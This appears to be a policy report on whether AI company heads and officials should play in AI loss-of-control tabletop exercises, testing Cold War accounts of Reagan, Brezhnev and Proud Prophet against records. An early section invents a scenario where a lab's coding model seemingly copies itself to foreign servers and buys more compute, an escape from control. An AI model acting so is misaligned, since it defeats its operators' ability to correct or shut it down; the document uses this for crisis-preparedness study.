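# Should AI company heads and senior officials play in loss-of-control exercises? The Cold War evidence and the AI record

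## The proposal and the argument from the Cold War

The proposal is that principals, the people who would make the decisions in a real crisis, should play in simulated AI crises. They would include a handful of senior officials and the heads of the frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models. Governments and armed forces have run simulated crises for decades, often with more junior people in the senior roles. One argument for having the principals themselves play comes from the Cold War, when leaders supposedly went through simulated nuclear war, disliked what they saw, and became more careful.

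### What a loss-of-control exercise is

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and the operators cannot reliably correct them or shut them down. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, compared existing definitions and found that they differ on how capable a system must be and on whether people could ever regain control. The researchers sort cases by degree. A deviation causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult and perhaps very costly to contain, though containment is possible. Strict loss of control is permanent, and their example is human extinction.

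*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction, between incidents where regaining control would be extremely costly and incidents where it would be impossible. Most exercises should cover the first kind. Engineers would handle a deviation without involving a minister, and once control is permanently lost, the players have little left to decide.

A tabletop exercise is a discussion-based simulation in which people in assigned roles respond to a fictional crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format that the think tank RAND uses. Ten to sixteen people meet for two hours, in this case as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council. An expert briefs them, they ask questions, and a facilitator playing the National Security Advisor leads them towards a recommendation for the president.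 In a second turn the situation changes, usually for the worse, and they decide again. The facilitator then asks them to look back at their first decisions. Notetakers record the discussion, and the organisers write an after-action report on what happened and what they learned.

In a hypothetical exercise, the players are the leaders of a fictional lab. At nine in the morning, their security staff report that the model that writes most of the company's code appears to have copied itself to rented servers abroad, though a thief may have copied it and left a misleading trail. Ten minutes later, the facilitator tells them that a cloud provider has noticed the account renting those servers buying more computing power, and that a reporter is asking questions. The lab can cut the model off everywhere at once, but that would halt the hospitals and payment firms that depend on it, and the security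 staff would lose their best chance of tracing the copies. The players have twenty minutes to decide. If they wait, the next turn opens with more copies. If they cut the model off, it opens with a hospital in trouble and a rival lab still running a similar model.

A player makes decisions in the exercise, an observer watches, and a stand-in plays a principal's role for them. In the invented case, the lab's head of policy might stand in for a chief executive who is on a plane. Stand-ins are common. Anderson (2022), drawing on several years as a senior US defence official, wrote in *The Value of Nuclear Crisis Simulations* that a colonel or an even more junior officer often plays the civilian leaders in strategic wargames. Anderson played the Secretary of Defense in part of a 2020 nuclear exercise. In the four RAND runs that Smith and colleagues report, 7 of the 50 players were current or former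 US government principals. Senior people can also be stand-ins. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played Cabinet members.

The distinction between player and observer also matters for the Cold War evidence. Some of the events were command post exercises, in which headquarters staffs practise making decisions and communicating without moving forces, and a head of state could attend one without making any decisions.

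### Changing minds, rehearsing, learning

Organisers want different things from these events, often from the same one. Intelligence Rising is a role-playing simulation of AI futures that began at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). One aim listed in CSER's *Intelligence Rising* is to change minds, by making radically transformative AI and its risks feel more plausible to policy teams in government and companies. Another is to research how those same people think about AI competition.

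RAND's exercises are also research. Smith and colleagues wanted to learn which judgments the players struggled over, which capabilities they lacked and which plans somebody should write in advance. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) instead recommend rehearsal, in which AI developers set escalation protocols and hold regular training exercises to make sure the protocols work.

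These purposes call for different designs. An organiser who wants to change a leader's mind will be tempted to write the worst ending. That script spoils the event as research, because a leader steered into disaster shows little about what they would do unsteered. Rehearsal can tolerate heavy scripting. *Wargaming for Catastrophe* (2020) is a set of short statements collected during the COVID-19 pandemic by War Room, the US Army War College's online journal. In it, Rex Brynen, a political scientist who works on conflict simulation, wrote that scripted exercises are good for practising skills and introducing people to the issues and to each other, but weaker when the aim is a deep discussion.

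Kristan Wheaton, in the same collection, pointed out that a wargame typically teaches players the model that underlies it, which is always a simplification and may not be the right one. This matters a great deal when the player runs a frontier lab and the model is a guess about how an uncontrolled AI system would behave, but hardly at all when the exercise is checking whether the emergency phone list works.

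### What a leader might conclude

People who hope to change a leader's mind usually want a particular change, but the leader may draw a different lesson. In this report, a cautious lesson favours restraint, slowing down, agreement with rivals or stronger means of stopping; a hawkish lesson favours racing, arming, striking first or handing more power to one's own systems; and a reputational lesson is about managing blame, the press and legislators after a disaster.

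The chief executive in the invented case could leave with any of these lessons. They might order a tested shutdown procedure that spares the hospitals, and telephone the rival lab. They might instead notice that the rival gained by continuing to run, and resolve never to be the one who stops. Or they might hire a better communications team. Top executives at AI companies are already gaming out the political backlash to a catastrophe, according to *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026).

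*It is time to start war gaming for AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls for exercises with key decision-makers in government and industry. One commenter also feared a hawkish outcome and was reluctant to take the idea to the military in case officers came away excited by the capabilities.

A hawkish lesson can be correct. If the rival's model really is the more dangerous one, stopping first may make everybody less safe. According to Curi, most cybersecurity professionals see AI as the only answer to the misuse of models that anyone can already download, and a leader could reasonably reach the same view in an exercise. A cautious lesson can be mistaken if the scenario exaggerated the danger. Whether either lesson is sound depends on how well the scenario matched the world.

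### The argument in five premises

Nobody appears to have set out the whole argument from the Cold War in print. Its parts are scattered over essays, forum posts and defence journals, and assembled they come to five premises:

1. Cold War leaders went through simulated nuclear catastrophe in person.
2. The experience changed their views.
3. The change favoured restraint, and it reached policy.
4. Simulated AI catastrophes would have the same effect on lab heads and senior officials.
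5. Exercises achieve this better than cheaper means, such as briefings.

The closest published version is *Play to prevent* (Rautenbach 2025), a commentary for the European Leadership Network. Rautenbach opens with Proud Prophet, a 1983 US wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange, says that the game shocked its participants and contributed to a shift in US policy, and recommends wargames about AI. But the AI is decision-support software in nuclear command systems. Rautenbach wants many repeated, controlled games that produce data, and does not ask for lab heads to play. The Effective Altruism Forum post proposes exercises with industry and government leaders, but it models them on five exercises on American democracy that the Brennan Center ran in 2024 and does not discuss the Cold War.

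It is less clear than the argument implies how many Cold War leaders took part. Besides the players of Proud Prophet, the most important examples are Ronald Reagan and Leonid Brezhnev, and a few striking stories are limited evidence for designing exercises. Hoover Institution's *Games People Play* discusses American games of 1964 that had top players and whose results reached the level of the defence secretary, but hearing a game's results is different from playing it. Lincoln Bloomfield, an MIT political scientist who directed political games in Germany and Moscow during the Cold War, wrote in The Christian Science Monitor's *Use gaming to hone foreign policy* that such games were "virtually unknown at the White House and cabinet level."

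The belief that minds changed rests on conversion accounts, which are reports that a simulated catastrophe changed a leader's views. Some come from memoirs and interviews, and a person who recalls a change of heart decades later already knows how the Cold War ended. In Reagan's case, a film may also have played a part. *Someone should fund an AGI Blockbuster*, an online essay arguing for a film about AI, repeats the story that the 1983 television film *The Day After* depressed Reagan so much that it contributed to his reversal on arms control. Anyone who credits an exercise with the same reversal has to separate its effect from the film's. The film also poses a problem for the fifth premise, since watching it takes a president only one evening.

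In the case of Proud Prophet, Rautenbach says the change did reach policy and moved it toward restraint. Bloomfield gave a less encouraging example. Six months before the invasion of Iraq, a State Department game with more than thirty experts pointed to the need for more troops and allies and for keeping the Iraqi army in being, but the president's inner circle did not take in the findings because they conflicted with the president's mind-set. An advocate of having principals play can reply that the wrong people were playing, though a sceptic can answer that a president with a fixed view might have played the game and kept the view.

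Some direct testimony, such as Steven Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, supports extending the argument from nuclear leaders to AI leaders. But Adler, who played the AI system in the simulation, was not a lab head, and he had worked on safety at OpenAI, so the danger was not new to him.

The lab heads' minds may also not need changing. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) found that Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that the frontier needs regulating. These positions are already cautious, but nobody can tell from a signature whether the signer would switch off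 a profitable model on twenty minutes' notice and ambiguous evidence. An exercise might help to find out, but its purpose would then be learning or rehearsal rather than changing minds.

The comparison with briefings has had the least scrutiny. Colonel Ken Gilliam, who directed strategic wargaming at the US Army War College, wrote in the War Room collection: "Hearing testimony or reading reports is different than direct experience, including a synthetic one." That is plausible, but he offered no measurement of the difference. A briefing doesn't always save much time either, since the RAND exercise format takes two hours and no preparation. Anderson, who favours simulations, concedes that they can give leaders only a taste of the pressure of a real nuclear crisis.

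### Three positions

**Principals should take part.** In a real emergency, one or two people will have hours to make the decision, and they should not be facing the problem for the first time. Jim Lacey of Marine Corps University argued in the War Room collection that national leaders almost never get practice at national crises, and that repeated wargaming is the only way to provide it because real crises can't be arranged. Ed McGrady, a game designer, gave the example of Hurricane Pam, a planning game held in New Orleans about a year before Hurricane Katrina. It identified many of the problems Katrina would bring, but it was played without senior leaders and its lessons were not acted on. Gilliam wanted the people who will make the real decisions to play or, if they can't, their trusted agents.

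Anderson makes the fullest case for including senior civilians and wants Congress to compel them to take part if necessary. A 2021 defence act already requires two senior Pentagon officials to take part in US Strategic Command's annual exercises. None of these four was writing about AI. Anderson's reasons also differ from the hopes behind the Cold War argument, since one benefit Anderson expects is more credible nuclear deterrence.

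The argument for keeping leaders out is that their choices in a game are worth stealing and their presence keeps others from speaking freely. Bloomfield held that presidents cannot play themselves "without risking damaging leaks", and proposed White House games in which deputies play their chiefs, opposite the country's best experts and free of intimidation. A lab head's leaked remarks might also reach rivals, investors and opposing lawyers.

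Stephen Downes-Martin, then a research fellow at the US Naval War College, made a different argument in the War Room collection. He argued that officials often have no reason to plan for events beyond the next election or budget, so organisers should run games with the officials' trusted staff, who can then persuade them to take the subject seriously. He would build those games around the damage that failure could do to the decision-makers themselves. That may well get their attention, but it also seems likely to produce lessons about reputation.

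**One position is that the exercises should be used only for rehearsal.** They would not aim at conversion, and participants would practise things that somebody can check afterwards, such as whether the security staff knew whom to call, how long the shutdown order took to reach the data centre, and who had the authority to give it. This position doesn't depend on any theory about what happened to Reagan or on any of the three historical premises. It also fits existing duties, since California's Senate Bill 53 counts loss of control among the critical safety incidents that frontier developers must identify, respond to and report. Somani and colleagues come closest to this position, although they recommend rehearsal without ruling out other uses. The main difficulty follows from their own finding that the industry's safety frameworks have no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident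 should trigger an emergency response. At many companies, the principals would therefore first have to decide what they are rehearsing.

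## Cold War testimony checked against the records

The belief that Cold War leaders personally experienced simulated nuclear catastrophe and were changed by it rests mainly on three exercises. Ronald Reagan visited an American one in March 1982. Leonid Brezhnev took part in a Soviet one in 1972. In 1983, according to people who helped to run it, the US Secretary of Defense secretly made the decisions in a wargame called Proud Prophet, without the players knowing he was involved. The accounts of leaders being changed come from people who were in the room or close to it, but who spoke or wrote 18 to 39 years later. Some records from the time are now public for the two American exercises, but censors have blacked out much of them.

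### Reagan and Ivy League 82

Ivy League 82 was a command post exercise that the Pentagon ran from 1 to 5 March 1982. Its staff practised carrying out the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), the US plan for nuclear war, and tested warning and communications before and during an attack. William Rogers, a former Secretary of State, played the president, and Richard Helms, a former CIA director, played the vice president. Two other exercises ran alongside it to test whether the government and a line of presidential successors could keep working if Washington were destroyed. *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War*, from the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, collects the planning papers that the Archive has got declassified.

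The official scenario is still secret, but officials leaked an outline to the Wall Street Journal within the month. In the outline, fighting broke out in South Korea, Southwest Asia and Europe. Soviet forces used chemical weapons on US troops and a nuclear weapon on a US ship, and Rogers answered the chemical attack with tactical nuclear weapons. On the fourth day a Soviet strike of 5,000 megatons killed the exercise president in the White House, and Helms ordered the SIOP attack in return.

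Reagan made none of these decisions. The Pentagon invited him to watch the nuclear decision for half an hour on 4 March, apparently without knowing that his staff had already scheduled a visit for 1 March. According to the president's Daily Diary, the official log of his movements, he was with the players in the White House Situation Room on the afternoon and early evening of 1 March, and a photograph shows him sitting with Rogers. On 5 March he telephoned the players from his ranch and told them he prayed they would "never have to use the procedures we have tested" and that the nation was better off for their work. The Archive's editors describe no other involvement.

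The story of a shaken president comes from Thomas Reed, a former Secretary of the Air Force and an old acquaintance of Reagan's, who handled nuclear matters at the White House. In his 2004 memoir, *At the Abyss*, Reed wrote that Reagan saw a preview of the scenario in the Situation Room, in which a Soviet attack turned much of the United States into "a sea of red". In his diary for that day, Reagan wrote about working on speeches for a trip and did not mention the exercise.

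The missing diary entry proves little, because the exercise was secret and a president might well keep secrets out of a diary. But it leaves Reed's memory, twenty-two years later, as the only evidence that the moment happened. The official log confirms the visit, but it doesn't list a Saturday 27 February briefing that Reed described, about how the president would receive information and send orders in a nuclear crisis. The Archive's editors think that meeting may have gone unrecorded. Reed also calls the exercise by a different name, "Ivy Leaf", perhaps because government reviewers checked the manuscript for secrets before publication.

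Reed also had a stake in the story because he had pressed for Reagan to receive proper briefings. In a memorandum of 4 February 1982, he called them "absolutely essential". The reasons he gave then were the country's safety, the president's own safety, and that Reagan would understand the exercise better, rather than that the briefings would make him more cautious.

Reed's memoir doesn't really describe a conversion either, because Reagan's distaste for the subject came before the exercise. Reed recalled that Reagan's questions were those of a man working to understand the consequences of a nuclear exchange, but he also found it impressive that Reagan had agreed so promptly to take part, given his "personal distaste for the subject". The Archive's editors agree that this distaste was much older. Reagan had wanted for years to find ways of abolishing nuclear weapons and was hostile to the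 idea that he might have to decide on their use. Before he took office, top advisers had wondered whether he would order retaliation at all. The editors think it possible that what he heard in 1982 strengthened these feelings, but conclude that his reaction to the exercise and to the briefing before it "remains unknown."

On 26 February, three days before the exercise began, Reagan went to the Situation Room for what was very probably a one-hour briefing on the SIOP and on the Soviet attack plan as US planners imagined it, with Reed as "stage manager". The briefing outline put possible American deaths at 80 million in the absence of civil defence. If something affected Reagan that week, it may have been this briefing and not the exercise, which complicates the case for exercises because they are supposed to improve on simpler methods such as briefings.

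Part of the outline was also wrong. It offered the president the option of sparing certain cities, but according to Frank Miller, a former Pentagon official whom the editors quote, the planners had defined a city in a way that meant an order to spare them would still have destroyed them. It also listed launching while under attack as a choice, though in practice the military regarded that decision as its own. If the briefers kept to the outline, Reagan left with a false picture of what he could order. Kristan Wheaton warns that players absorb the model underlying a game, and the same applies to a principal in a briefing.

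Officials wrote a lot about Ivy League afterwards, nearly all of it about procedure. Fred Iklé, the Pentagon's policy chief, wanted the government to prepare in advance for using the hotline to Moscow. John McMahon, a senior CIA official, complained that the exercise president was overwhelmed by intelligence reports that nobody had filtered. Another CIA official found the companion exercise on presidential succession "a hodgepodge of both realistic and implausible play". When both sides' bombers were three hours from their targets, the command post had become absorbed in how to reconstitute Congress. One designated successor, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, had trouble following the SIOP briefing although he had served on the armed services committees of both houses. The Joint Staff's assessment ran to more than 1,100 pages, of which the government has released a censored excerpt.

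Rehearsals produce useful findings like these, but a historian can learn almost nothing from them about whether anyone had a change of heart. The only evidence of the players' mood is an account, without a named source, that they applauded when Helms gave the order to retaliate. If they did, it is hard to believe that the simulated nuclear war had chastened them.

### Brezhnev at the launch button

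The Brezhnev story comes from a single Soviet general, Andrian Danilevich, who had served on the General Staff from 1964 and had directed the writing of its main secret manual on strategy. Between 1989 and 1994 John Hines, a former US Army officer and Soviet specialist, interviewed retired Soviet officials for a study the Pentagon had commissioned. Danilevich was the most talkative of them. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull 1995) prints the records of those interviews.

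In a September 1992 interview that Hines taped, Danilevich said the General Staff had held three exercises in the early 1970s on the consequences of an American first strike. Brezhnev, Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin, Defence Minister Andrei Grechko and several members of the government took part in the last one, in 1972. The staff showed them computer predictions that the armed forces would fall to a thousandth of their strength, 80 million citizens would be dead, 85% of Soviet industry would be gone, and radiation of 3,000 roentgens, far above a lethal dose, would cover the European part of the country. Danilevich said Brezhnev and Kosygin were "visibly terrified".

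The exercise also included three launches of intercontinental missiles carrying dummy warheads, and Brezhnev had a button to push at the appropriate time. Danilevich said he was standing next to Grechko, who was next to Brezhnev. According to Danilevich, when the moment came Brezhnev was pale, his hand trembled, and he asked Grechko several times whether this was really just an exercise.

Real missiles with dummy warheads were about to be launched, so Brezhnev may have asked whether the button was safe only as a sensible check. He may also have been recoiling from nuclear war. Either way, he was not deciding anything in the exercise, because the organisers had fixed in advance when the button would be pushed.

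Hines spoke to Danilevich repeatedly, so his accounts can be compared. In December 1990 Danilevich had said, without describing a particular occasion, that Brezhnev grew nervous in exercises even thinking about nuclear weapons and would tremble when he had to make a decision about them. That record is a paraphrase from notes of a meeting at which two other Americans were present, so the difference may lie with the note-taker. In December 1992 Danilevich again placed the shock in 1972, but named Brezhnev, Nikolai Podgorny and other senior Politburo members as the audience. In this version the strike wiped out all the ground and naval forces and 80% of strategic aviation, and radiation ranged from 400 to 3,000 roentgens. The two lists of people are both partial and could both be right. Both 1992 interviews describe a simulated American strike in 1972 that shocked the leadership.

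Danilevich was not a neutral witness, though. He had written the summary of the 1972 study, and he said that it never appeared because its message was too damaging to morale and that all the results "were buried". If so, he had some reason to remember the study as having a powerful effect on the one audience that saw it. He also tended to present the General Staff as understanding nuclear war and the politicians as preferring not to think about it. In their last interview, in December 1994, he told Hines that the Politburo and the Central Committee had no real idea what they were doing in strategic nuclear planning.

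Danilevich also described what followed the study, which people who cite Brezhnev's trembling hand as evidence of a cautious lesson usually leave out. He said the staff added coefficients to its models that artificially lowered the damage, for instance by assuming that some warheads would miss or fail to explode. This made nuclear war look more acceptable. In the same interview, he said planners also responded to the terrible picture of 1972 by planning a first strike, reasoning that whoever struck first would win, until changes in technology undid the policy. (He insisted in another interview that nobody at the top ever discussed a first strike as a practical matter.) Brezhnev's aversion led him to leave military decisions to the defence minister and let him choose what forces to build. The political leaders never took part in such an exercise again.

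The witness who reported Brezhnev's fear also reported that the planners drew a hawkish lesson and that Brezhnev avoided the subject. That avoidance does not quite fit any of the three types of lesson, cautious, hawkish or reputational. An organiser hoping to frighten chief executives ought to consider that they too might find the subject unbearable and leave it to somebody else.

Danilevich is not entirely consistent about political leaders avoiding the exercises either. Describing later exercises, he mentioned a colonel with a telephone link to the president or the chairman of the Supreme Soviet, who would receive options to choose from. That fits badly with a complete absence of political leaders, unless another officer played the leader.

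### The interviewers' own doubts

Hines and the other interviewers acknowledged the weaknesses of their method. They ranked transcripts of taped interviews first, then records made from notes, then summaries the interviewer wrote from memory shortly afterwards. Many of the Soviet subjects disliked tape recorders. When questions made subjects uncomfortable, the interviewers sometimes rephrased them or drew out a response with provocative statements or hints of what they already knew. They tried to see each person alone, to stop colleagues from agreeing on a story, but sometimes the people who arranged the meetings wanted to sit in. The interviewers called the resulting record inconsistent in its detail.

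Hines's doctoral thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (1995), draws on the same material and goes further into the problem of memory. Hines wrote that recall is often selective, defensive or self-promoting without the person knowing it, and that loyalty to an institution can colour what someone remembers about who did what. To address this, Hines put the same questions to people from different organisations and returned to the best-informed more than once. Hines also treated being surprised by information as a kind of validation, which is less convincing because surprise shows only that the interviewer did not plant the answer, not that the answer is true. Hines thanked Danilevich, who died in June 1995, as "a very important collaborator". That warmth is understandable after five years of conversations, but it is not ideal for checking a sole witness.

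Hines's account of the 1972 scene cites only Danilevich. The study behind it has some independent support, because Vitalii Tsygichko, who ran a modelling department for Soviet military intelligence, told Hines that the General Staff carried out major studies of nuclear effects in 1968 and 1972. But Tsygichko thought this analysis did not reach the decision process until the early 1980s, and Hines thought Danilevich had confirmed this. If so, whatever Brezhnev felt in 1972 took a long time to affect decisions.

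General Varfolomei Korobushin, first deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces for ten years, looks like a better candidate because he told Hines in December 1992 that he had participated "in all our nuclear exercises". He did not mention the Brezhnev scene in that interview, but nobody in the printed record asked him about it, so his silence is weak evidence. He contradicted Danilevich on another point, saying that Soviet forces never exercised limited nuclear strikes or considered them even in theory. Danilevich said that the General Staff had designed such strikes in detail. Hines asked Danilevich about contradictions like this in 1994, and Hines and colleagues recorded his explanation that the General Staff did not normally let the Rocket Forces into that planning. If that is true, a senior officer could wrongly believe he had seen every exercise.

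Documents could settle much of this, but nobody outside Russia appears to have had the relevant ones when Hines was working. Hines tried repeatedly to get useful material for the years after 1960 from the Central Committee and Defence Ministry archives, and failed. He argued that interviews have their own merits, since documents can show what happened but rarely why, and living people can answer questions. That is a fair defence of interviewing in general, but it is weaker for a scene with one witness, because every question goes to the same person.

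What Danilevich saw from two places along the line also deserves more trust than what he heard about Washington. He told Hines that, according to the information he received, American presidents took a very active part in nuclear exercises. Reagan's one visit and one telephone call in March 1982 hardly fit that description.

### Proud Prophet and the hidden secretary

Proud Prophet comes closest to what advocates of exercises for principals have in mind. Frank Jones, of the US Army War College, reconstructs it in War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, drawing mainly on a 2012 book by the political scientist Paul Bracken, a 2022 interview with the defence analyst Phillip Karber, and a New York Times article by William Langewiesche. The idea came from Thomas Schelling, an economist who had run wargames at RAND. He had wanted to hold a game about a superpower crisis during Kennedy's presidency,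 but Kennedy's defence secretary opposed it. In November 1981 Schelling met Reagan's Secretary of Defense, Caspar Weinberger, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They discussed a game that would test existing war plans under the stress of a crisis, with the two men personally involved.

Weinberger agreed, but worried that players would behave differently if they knew he was involved, and that a leak would reveal the game to the Soviet Union at a tense time. So he and General John Vessey, by then the chairman, took part through stand-ins. Karber represented Weinberger, and Ray Sitton, a retired Air Force general, represented Vessey, but Weinberger and Vessey made the real decisions. This arrangement addressed Lincoln Bloomfield's worries about leaks and intimidation, but it meant that very few people could observe how either man reacted.

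The game began in June 1983 and ran around the clock for twelve days spread over seven weeks. Several hundred people took part, from organizations including the armed forces, the CIA and the State Department. One team played the Soviet Union using Soviet war plans as American experts understood them, and Schelling led the umpires. Unlike the Soviet exercise, the game had no predetermined outcome.

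According to Karber and Langewiesche, the exercise opened with a biological attack on Bonn, which NATO took four days to trace. Warsaw Pact forces then invaded and used chemical weapons on NATO air bases. When the invaders began to break through, Weinberger ordered a limited number of low-yield nuclear artillery shells. The Soviet team replied in kind. Both sides then used larger weapons against ports, bridges and bases. They explained themselves over a hotline, but neither believed the other. With Western Europe and Poland in ruins and the United States mainland still untouched, Weinberger followed NATO doctrine to its last stage and ordered a general nuclear attack.

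Bracken, who served as a chronicler of the game, makes the largest claim for its effect. By his account, Weinberger and Vessey immediately rejected many of the strategic concepts in use, including launching on warning of an attack and using nuclear weapons early, as irresponsible or out of line with what US forces could do. The Archive's editors report his argument that the game moderated the Reagan administration's thinking and rhetoric about nuclear war, but add that "much needs to be learned about the game and its impact".

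Elsewhere Bracken described the main lesson differently, as Weinberger's discovery that "we were woefully unprepared to deal with a crisis" because nobody understood its dynamics. A defense secretary who concludes that he is unprepared may become more cautious, or may ask for better plans and more options. The Archive's editors write that smaller nuclear options became available only in the late 1980s, after Weinberger had insisted on them, and that Reagan gained a true option to launch under attack later in the decade. Neither fact disproves Bracken's account, but both cast some doubt on the idea that Weinberger discarded such concepts on the spot in 1983.

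Bracken published twenty-nine years after the game, and Karber gave his interview after thirty-nine. Both had good access, but Karber directed the small strategy group that created the game and reported directly to Weinberger, so he was judging his own work. The Cold War evidence comes from a rather small circle of people. Karber's group existed partly because Andrew Marshall, the head of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, had recommended it, and Marshall later sponsored the interviews with Danilevich and the other Soviet officials.

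The Pentagon has released the after-action report with heavy redactions, and according to Jones the released version contains neither the findings nor their implications for the real world. One surviving line supports part of the story: signals one side thinks simple and clear "are hard for the other side to understand, even in a game." This is evidence from 1983 that the organisers learned something about misreading an opponent, but only later testimony supports Weinberger's change of mind. The Hoover Institution's short entry on the game in its wargaming collection mentions Weinberger only as someone whose interests shaped the scenario. If he played and the concealment worked, the entry would not list him as a player, so the omission counts neither for nor against his having played.

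Reagan's part is just as uncertain. The Archive's editors write that nobody knows when Weinberger briefed him on the game, or even whether he did. Anyone who credits Proud Prophet with a change in Reagan has to assume that this briefing happened and discount the other influences on him in 1983, including the film *The Day After*.

The best-known number from the game is half a billion deaths. The Archive's editors take it from page 88 of Bracken's book, which says that half a billion people die in the initial exchanges and that at least as many would have died later from radiation and starvation. Half a billion is about the combined population of the United States and the Soviet Union at the time. Jones repeats the number as the result of the game but leaves out the later deaths and gives no source at that point. Neither Jones nor the editors cite the after-action report for it. The number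 may well be correct, since Bracken was there to keep a record and the scale is believable for a general nuclear war. But it can be traced back only to his book, published in 2012, and it is unknown whether the umpires produced it or, if they did, how.

### What retelling adds

The Brezhnev scene shows how these stories gain detail and support as people pass them on. In the taped interview of September 1992, in Hines's translation, Brezhnev asks, "are you sure this is just an exercise". In Hines's thesis the words are "this is definitely an exercise?" Danilevich was speaking Russian, so these could be two translations of one sentence. But the thesis also describes Brezhnev as "pale and perspiring", and the interview record doesn't mention perspiration. Hines may have heard this detail in another of his many hours with Danilevich, or he may have misremembered.

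The thesis also changes what Brezhnev asked. In the thesis, he wants assurance that the button will not set off real missile launches. In the interview, the plan included real launches with dummy warheads, and he wanted to know whether pushing the button would have real consequences. The thesis makes him look much more frightened of a harmless prop than the interview does.

The National Security Archive published the study online in 2009. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, correctly attributed the story to "a Soviet general who was present". They also noted that Marshall, the study's sponsor, was not entirely satisfied with it, although the doubt they identified concerned the role of the arms industry, not the exercise. A copy of the Archive's announcement on a military blog credits the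 story to "top Soviet generals". The blogger may have changed the wording, or the Archive may have corrected an earlier version. A reader who sees only the blog could believe that several generals independently remembered Brezhnev's trembling hand, but all the versions go back to Danilevich.

The Archive's editors instead leave out a detail about Proud Prophet. They put Weinberger and Vessey "among the lead players" but do not mention the stand-ins who concealed their involvement, which leaves the impression that the two men sat at the table with everyone else. That is a serious omission for anyone designing an exercise for chief executives, because the concealment made it possible for a principal to play at all.

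Errors of this kind do not show that the original witnesses were wrong, but they mean that three articles repeating a story are usually no better evidence than the first. An organiser who wants to rely on the story should find out who first told it. It also helps to separate what a witness could see from what he inferred. Danilevich could see Brezhnev's hand shake but not what Brezhnev concluded about nuclear war, and in none of the three cases does the account of the effect come from the leader himself.

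### The three cases compared

Proud Prophet was the only exercise in which a principal made free decisions inside a simulated catastrophe, and his role was hidden from the other players. Brezhnev listened to a damage estimate and had a button to push on cue, while Reagan watched a former Secretary of State play the president. The first premise of the argument holds for one defence secretary, one chairman of the Joint Chiefs and, in a much looser sense, Brezhnev. The second premise, that the experience changed their views, depends in every case on late testimony.

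| Exercise | What the leader did | Who reports the effect, and how long afterwards | What records from the time contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet exercise, 1972 | Brezhnev heard the predicted losses and had a launch button to push on cue | Danilevich, who wrote the study's summary; 18 to 20 years | Hines could not get access to the archives; Danilevich said the results "were buried" |
| Ivy League 82, March 1982 | Reagan visited once and telephoned once; Rogers played the president | Reed, who managed the briefings; 22 years | The official log confirms the visit; Reagan's personal diary has no mention of the exercise |
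| Proud Prophet, 1983 | Weinberger and Vessey made decisions through stand-ins | Bracken, the game's chronicler, 29 years; Karber, its co-creator and Weinberger's stand-in, 39 years | The after-action report is public, but without its findings; no known record of a briefing for Reagan |

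## What leaders did after simulated catastrophes

Governments date and file their decisions, which makes them more reliable evidence than witnesses' memories of what a leader felt. If a simulated nuclear war made a leader more careful, some restraint should appear in the directives, budgets and treaties issued afterwards. In the American and Soviet cases, both restraint and rearmament followed, and most of the decisions had causes that predated the exercise.

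### Reagan's directives of 1982

On 20 May 1982, eleven weeks after Ivy League 82, Ronald Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 32 (NSDD-32), a secret order that set overall US strategy. The directive, the White House's *U.S. National Security Strategy* (1982), gave first priority in rebuilding the armed forces to strategic nuclear weapons. It also called for "a capability to sustain protracted nuclear conflict", which would require weapons, command posts and communications that still worked long after the first strikes. In September Reagan signed NSDD-55, on continuity of government. Its text is still secret, but according to the National Security Archive it included the plan for dispersing and hiding presidential successors that officials had rehearsed alongside Ivy League in March.

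The policy behind these orders was older than the exercise, so they are weak evidence that watching a simulated attack destroy his country led Reagan to ask for the means to fight on. In NSDD-32 he told the Pentagon to build this capability according to three of his own earlier directives and two of Jimmy Carter's. On 3 February 1982, a month before Ivy League, he asked in the White House's *US Civil Defense Policy* (1982) for a civil defence programme that would let Americans survive "even in a protracted general war". The Reagan Library's *National Security Strategy* (2021) lists a file from February 1982 on the study that became NSDD-32. Richard Halloran, who broke the story of the Pentagon's matching plans in the New York Times, wrote in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Protracted Nuclear War* (2008) that officials had been drafting them since 1981.

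NSDD-55 is more plausibly a consequence of the exercise, since officials tested the succession scheme in March and the president approved it in September. But he could have approved it without changing his views, because a rehearsal is supposed to lead to such decisions and the scheme dated from the Carter years.

Other events that spring could support the opposite reading. At a press conference in March, Reagan said of nuclear war that "everybody would be a loser", and in April he declared that it "cannot be won and must never be fought". An advocate of exercises could trace the April statement to Ivy League. Halloran instead says Reagan was backtracking after a political backlash against officials who had talked about fighting and winning a nuclear war. A month after the April statement, Reagan signed NSDD-32, which itself listed "equitable and verifiable arms control agreements" among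 its aims.

The United States and the Soviet Union did not sign the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty until December 1987, more than five years after Ivy League and four after Proud Prophet. An article in War on the Rocks credits Reagan's ambition, the bureaucratic skill of his arms adviser Paul Nitze, and Mikhail Gorbachev's wish to reduce or abolish nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive adds that the administration gradually realised how badly some American actions had frightened Moscow in 1983. Negotiation was already official policy before Proud Prophet. According to the State Department's history of the period, the directive NSDD-75, which Reagan signed in January 1983, combined negotiation with resistance to Soviet expansion and internal pressure on the Soviet system.

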